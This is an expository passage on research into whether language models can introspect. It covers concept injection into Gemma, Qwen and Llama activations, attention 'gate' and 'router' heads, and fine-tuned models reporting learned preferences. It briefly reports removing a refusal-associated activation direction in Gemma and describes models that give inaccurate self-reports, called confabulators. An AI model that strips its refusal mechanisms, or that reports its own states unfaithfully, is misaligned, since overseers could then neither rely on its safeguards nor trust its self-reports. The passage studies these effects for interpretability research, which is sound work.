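Training may also suppress the reports. When Macar and colleagues removed a direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests, the detection rate rose from 11% to 64% and the false-report rate rose from 0% to 7%. Separately, they trained a single set of numbers to add to the network. This raised the detection rate by 75 percentage points on concepts outside the training set, without increasing false reports. The low success rates in ordinary tests therefore underestimate what these models can detect.

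Direct training can make models very reliable at detecting interference. Joshua Fonseca Rivera and David Demitri Africa trained a Qwen model that succeeded on 95.5% of trials with no false reports. Singh and colleagues cite this model but give such results less weight because the training may have installed a new detector instead of revealing a general ability.

### Finding the altered word

Zou and colleagues object that the features Macar's group used come from a separately trained approximation of the network, so they may not exactly match the network's own computation. They also wanted a task whose answers they could score without using another language model to interpret them.

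Zou and colleagues showed a model ten labelled words and injected a concept into its activations at one of the words, or at none. The model had to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model had no earlier part of its answer to read. They tested three models. In a preliminary round, they selected the 300 concepts whose injections each model located best, then tested that model on 100 of them with new lists of words. The accuracy figures therefore apply to concepts already known to work fairly well.

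| Model | Located the injection, average | Correctly answered "none", average | Located the injection, labels 0–9 in order | Located a random pattern, same labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% | 48% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% | 72% | 7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% | 84% | 0% |

The averages cover six ways of labelling the words. All three models did much better than the 10% expected from guessing among ten words, but performance depended heavily on the labels. When the digits were shuffled, Llama reported an injection on 87% of the trials that had none.

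To find the parts of the network responsible, Zou and colleagues recorded the outputs of different parts in one run and substituted them in another. They concentrated on attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. They found 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers of each model, about 3% to 4% of all its heads, that affected whether the model reported an injection. One or two "router heads" in a later layer affected where the model reported one.

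To test this division, the researchers combined the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one word with the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another. The models named the word from the router heads' run on 38% to 40% of trials and the word from the gate heads' run on 3% to 5%. When the researchers restored the gate heads' normal outputs, the models answered "none" much more often, even when the router heads still carried information about the injection's position.

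Disrupting different parts of the machine has different effects, as it does in the monkey's frontal cortex. The experiment also shows that information about an injection's location has to pass a further stage before the machine can report it, and that this stage can block the information.

### Why they disagree about anomaly detection

Singh's group treats anomaly detection as an alternative to introspection, whereas Zou and colleagues think it can be part of introspection. Applying Lindsey's criteria, they say a model has introspective access if it detects a change in its own activations and the change causes its report by an internal route, without translating directly into the answer. They argue that the gate heads show that the change does not translate directly.

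This reading of Lindsey's fourth criterion is weaker than his wording suggests, because he asks for a representation of the state itself, such as "a thought about love". Zou's experiment shows an intermediate stage that controls the report, but a stage can do this without representing a thought. For example, a burglar alarm may have one circuit that controls whether it rings and another that lights a lamp for the room where a window has opened. Disconnecting the first circuit silences the alarm while the second still carries information about the room, but the alarm has no thoughts about either circuit.

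Zou and colleagues also argue that a generic anomaly detector would have responded to random patterns of the same size, and the models didn't. This counts against Singh's imagined rule, which depends only on the size of the activations. So does their finding that concepts the models located well changed the gate heads' inputs only slightly more than other concepts did, but in ways that much more closely matched what those heads were set up to read.

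A more selective detector could still explain the results. Most random changes to a network's activations probably have little effect on its processing, so a detector that responds only to changes that affect processing would miss random patterns too. The comparison is also uneven because the researchers selected concepts that were easy to locate but did not select among the random patterns.

As another control, the researchers replaced one of the ten words with the concept word itself, without an injection. The models located the replacement on only about 1% to 10% of trials, so the concept's meaning alone was not enough for them to find it. But an ordinary word doesn't stand out in a list of unrelated words. A fairer comparison would use something in the text that does stand out, especially because the researchers injected very close to the input, at the first layer in Llama and Gemma.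 An injection there may be more like showing the network a word that doesn't exist than giving it an unexpected thought.

The disagreement is much like the one between Shea's group and Carruthers and Williams over whether a monkey's signal is *about* its memory. Researchers can trace the signal much further in a network than in a monkey, but they still disagree about what it represents.

Work from July 2026 by Wes Gurnee and colleagues, including Lindsey, may help explain why models report some states and not others. Zou and colleagues describe it as characterising which representations a model can put into words. Its title claims that these representations form a "global workspace", a term from a theory of consciousness for information that many processes can use at once. A representation can be available for report without being the object of a second-order thought. A person, for example,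 can say that it is raining without thinking about her belief that it is.

### Reports about learned preferences

Injected concepts are artificial, and models never meet them in training. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, studied reports about something a model had learned. They fine-tuned Qwen3 32B to make choices for 100 characters with random preferences. For example, it might choose washing machines for Gregor Samsa. Each character valued an option by

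U(x) = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + p₅x₅,

where the x's are five attributes such as noise and price, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and the p's are the character's weights. If Gregor's weights were −100 for noise and −20 for price, with the other attributes equal, he would prefer the quietest and most expensive machine (−20) to the loudest and cheapest (−100).

The model was shown which options the characters preferred, but not the weights. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked it how heavily it had weighted each attribute. After 1,000 training steps, the preferences implied by its choices correlated with the intended ones at 0.82, but with its reports at only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. Its reports became accurate long after its choices did, although nobody had trained it to report anything.

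Atkinson and colleagues wanted to know whether they could tell models that reported accurately from those that didn't without reading the reports. They trained 32 pairs of models. In each pair, one model started from the earlier stage of training and the other from the later stage. Both models in a pair learned the same new character's preferences and chose well, but only the models from the later stage reported accurately. They then estimated how much each part of the newly trained component contributed to choosing and how much to reporting.

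They compared the two sets of contributions by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the sets have the same proportions and 0 if they are unrelated. The similarity averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. In the accurate reporters, layer 38 contributed most to both tasks. In the inaccurate ones, layer 38 contributed most to reporting, but layer 49 contributed most to choosing. Perhaps the inaccurate reporters had stored the preferences too late in the network for the process that produces reports to use them.

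An experiment with a smaller model supports this idea. Qwen3 14B did not learn to report its preferences accurately when the researchers trained all 40 of its layers. It did much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20, which forced it to store the preferences in earlier layers.

The method can't yet assess an individual model, because the scores of the two groups overlapped. In the main comparison, all the accurate reporters had started from the later stage of training and all the inaccurate ones from the earlier stage, so some other difference between these stages could have affected the similarity scores. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate reporter with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", one whose report happens to be right but comes from a different source than its choices. The shoppers who compared stockings would have been correct confabulators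 if the reason they gave had happened to be the real one.

If the method works more widely, it could help researchers check whether a report is grounded when they cannot verify it otherwise. It would not show that the report expresses a second-order thought. The model was choosing on behalf of characters, so it may have stored something like "Gregor dislikes noise" and used this both to choose a machine and to report the weights. The report and the choice would then depend on the same internal state, but that state would represent Gregor, not the model's own thinking.
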